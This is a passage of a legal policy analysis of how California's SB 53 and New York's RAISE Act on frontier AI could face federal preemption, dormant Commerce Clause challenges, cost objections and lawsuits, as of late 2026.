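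The Commerce Department's pages support Jung, though not conclusively. The order relies on the Secretary's powers under the statute that governs the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's *Newsroom* lists no evaluation of state AI laws. But its latest entries, from when NTIA had approved 50 of 56 state and territorial broadband plans, may predate the March deadline.

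The order also told Commerce to withhold some of the broadband program's money from states with onerous AI laws. According to Jung, the notice of that condition had not appeared by June either. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) puts the program's remaining money at $21 billion in early September. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still waiting at the end of that month to learn how they could use all of it. The delay is consistent with an unfinished list, but the agency also had other questions to settle about the money.

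The March list almost certainly never appeared, and there is no sign of a later one, so California's opponents can't fairly claim that the department has condemned SB 53.

A list would not have invalidated any law, but it would have started a process at the Federal Communications Commission that threatens frontier laws more directly. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the commission was supposed to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Since SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties, such a standard could displace more of them than of a law about hiring decisions. Jung reported in June that the missing evaluation had left the commission "in limbo".

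### The interstate-commerce argument

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. From this power, courts have inferred a limit called the **dormant Commerce Clause**, which bars states from interfering too much with that commerce even when Congress has not acted. States may not favor local businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they also may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that are clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Some courts also bar states from controlling business that takes place wholly in other states.

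Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) used this doctrine against the original RAISE Act in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI startups. They give the example of a developer in Washington State whose model is offered in New York by a customer. The act could apply to the developer even if it has never dealt with anyone in New York. They argue that the developer can't easily leave the New York market, especially if it has released the model openly. It also can't write a safety protocol for New York alone, because the protocol describes the whole model. If the product is free, the developer can't raise its price to cover the cost of complying.

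Perault and Ramaswamy think the benefits are small, because a malicious company could complete the required paperwork and still offer a harmful product. They leave the First Amendment aside as a separate subject but count compelled safety statements as one of the burdens on commerce. An opponent with a weak censorship claim can therefore reuse it as part of a commerce claim.

The best reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Supreme Court rejected the farmers' challenge and refused to hold that a law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. Four dissenting justices would have sent the case back for a lower court to consider the claim further, not struck the ban down, as Perault and Ramaswamy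 report. Those justices were considering costs of $290 million to $348 million. A few rich AI companies that can publish one framework for every state will struggle to show a comparable burden.

New York's amendment also addresses several of the objections. Hochul and the sponsors removed the ban on unsafe releases, which Perault and Ramaswamy had considered a bigger threat to startups than compliance costs. They also replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test that spares small companies the heaviest duties, and few startups can afford to train a frontier model anyway.

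The argument still has some force against New York. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled sales between companies outside the state. The RAISE Act makes a Texas company describe safety work that its employees do in Texas, though it sets no prices. California has a stronger position because several of the largest developers are headquartered there.

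Regulating how a model is developed keeps officials away from its opinions, which protects these acts from the charge of censorship. But it also makes them more vulnerable to the objection that they burden interstate commerce, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rules have effects everywhere. Perault and Ramaswamy advise states to regulate harmful uses inside their borders instead, such as fraud and discrimination. A legislature that followed this advice on discrimination could expect the same objections that federal officials made to Colorado's law.

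### Cost, trade secrets and the patchwork complaint

In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing costly rules on the rest of the country. The R Street Institute includes both New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law in its "AI Terrible Ten", but lists the RAISE Act under frontier safety and Colorado's law under anti-bias laws. These critics opposed both laws even though they recognized that the two cover different harms.

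Their complaint about a patchwork of conflicting laws is less persuasive against frontier acts than against AI laws in general. IAPP's *The new frontier* credits New York's amendment with "bringing New York neatly into alignment with California". Companies must still track different reporting deadlines and, in Illinois, arrange an audit, but they can use one definition of catastrophic risk throughout.

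Supporters answer the cost argument by pointing out, as Brookings does, that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do. But the *Pike* test compares a law's costs with its benefits, and if companies already do everything SB 53 requires, its benefits are as small as its costs. California would do better to cite Anthropic's warning that, without the law, companies might cut back their safety programs.

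SB 53's redaction clause removes much of the trade-secrets objection, though no court has decided how much a company may redact. Perault and Ramaswamy add that small developers required to assess "catastrophic" harms may neglect routine safety problems that affect more people. Newsom made a related complaint when he vetoed SB 1047. This criticism applies only to narrow laws, and a drafter who responded by covering everyday harms would lose the advantages of a narrow law.

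Narrower drafting seems to have helped in state politics. In a June Associated Press report, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, Levy (2026) found that legislators had stepped back from broad bills, including ones on bias in AI systems, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them. Despite the president's order, they returned with more targeted bills, some of them about catastrophes. But the governors worried mainly about the burden on industry, so this is evidence for modest duties as much as for avoiding speech regulation.

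### Preemption by Congress

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration turned to Congress. In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which, Jung reports, asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". That phrase could cover almost any state AI law. The Senate had already voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

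The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was more selective. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Jung explains that the draft left alone general laws and rules on how people deploy and use AI. Most chatbot child-safety rules and most of Colorado's new law on automated decisions would probably have survived. The bar would obviously have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their drafters had chosen to regulate development.

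The draft would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so its sponsors were prepared to displace the state laws while keeping much of their approach. A company might no longer have faced enforcement by California's Attorney General, but it would still have had to explain how it prevents a disaster.

Both politicians and industry opposed the draft. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it as a basis for discussion, and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted courts to interpret preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of state authority.

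State drafters can do little about this threat, since a valid federal law prevails over even a carefully written state law. But they can limit the damage by making each duty independent of the others. If Congress took over the regulation of safety frameworks, for example, a state might still be able to protect whistleblowers.

### The missing lawsuits

As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so no court has ruled on either act's compelled disclosures or its effects on interstate commerce.

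Among the developers that have not sued over SB 53, which has been in force since January, xAI is the most notable because it has sued over California's training-data law and Colorado's discrimination law. It may consider SB 53 harder to attack or easier to obey. It may also be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to decide its training-data appeal, which could give it a stronger precedent or none at all. Other large developers have less reason to sue because they already publish frameworks and would not want to explain to a judge why they object to planning for a biological attack.

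Private companies are reluctant to sue, which makes the Justice Department's work harder. Jung notes that the department depended on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would face greater obstacles if it brought its own. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also don't give the department an equal-protection claim like the one it used against Colorado.

The first legal challenge may come in New York. The RAISE Act's filing requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a large developer that objects to the act will soon have to comply, stop operating its frontier models in the state, or go to court.
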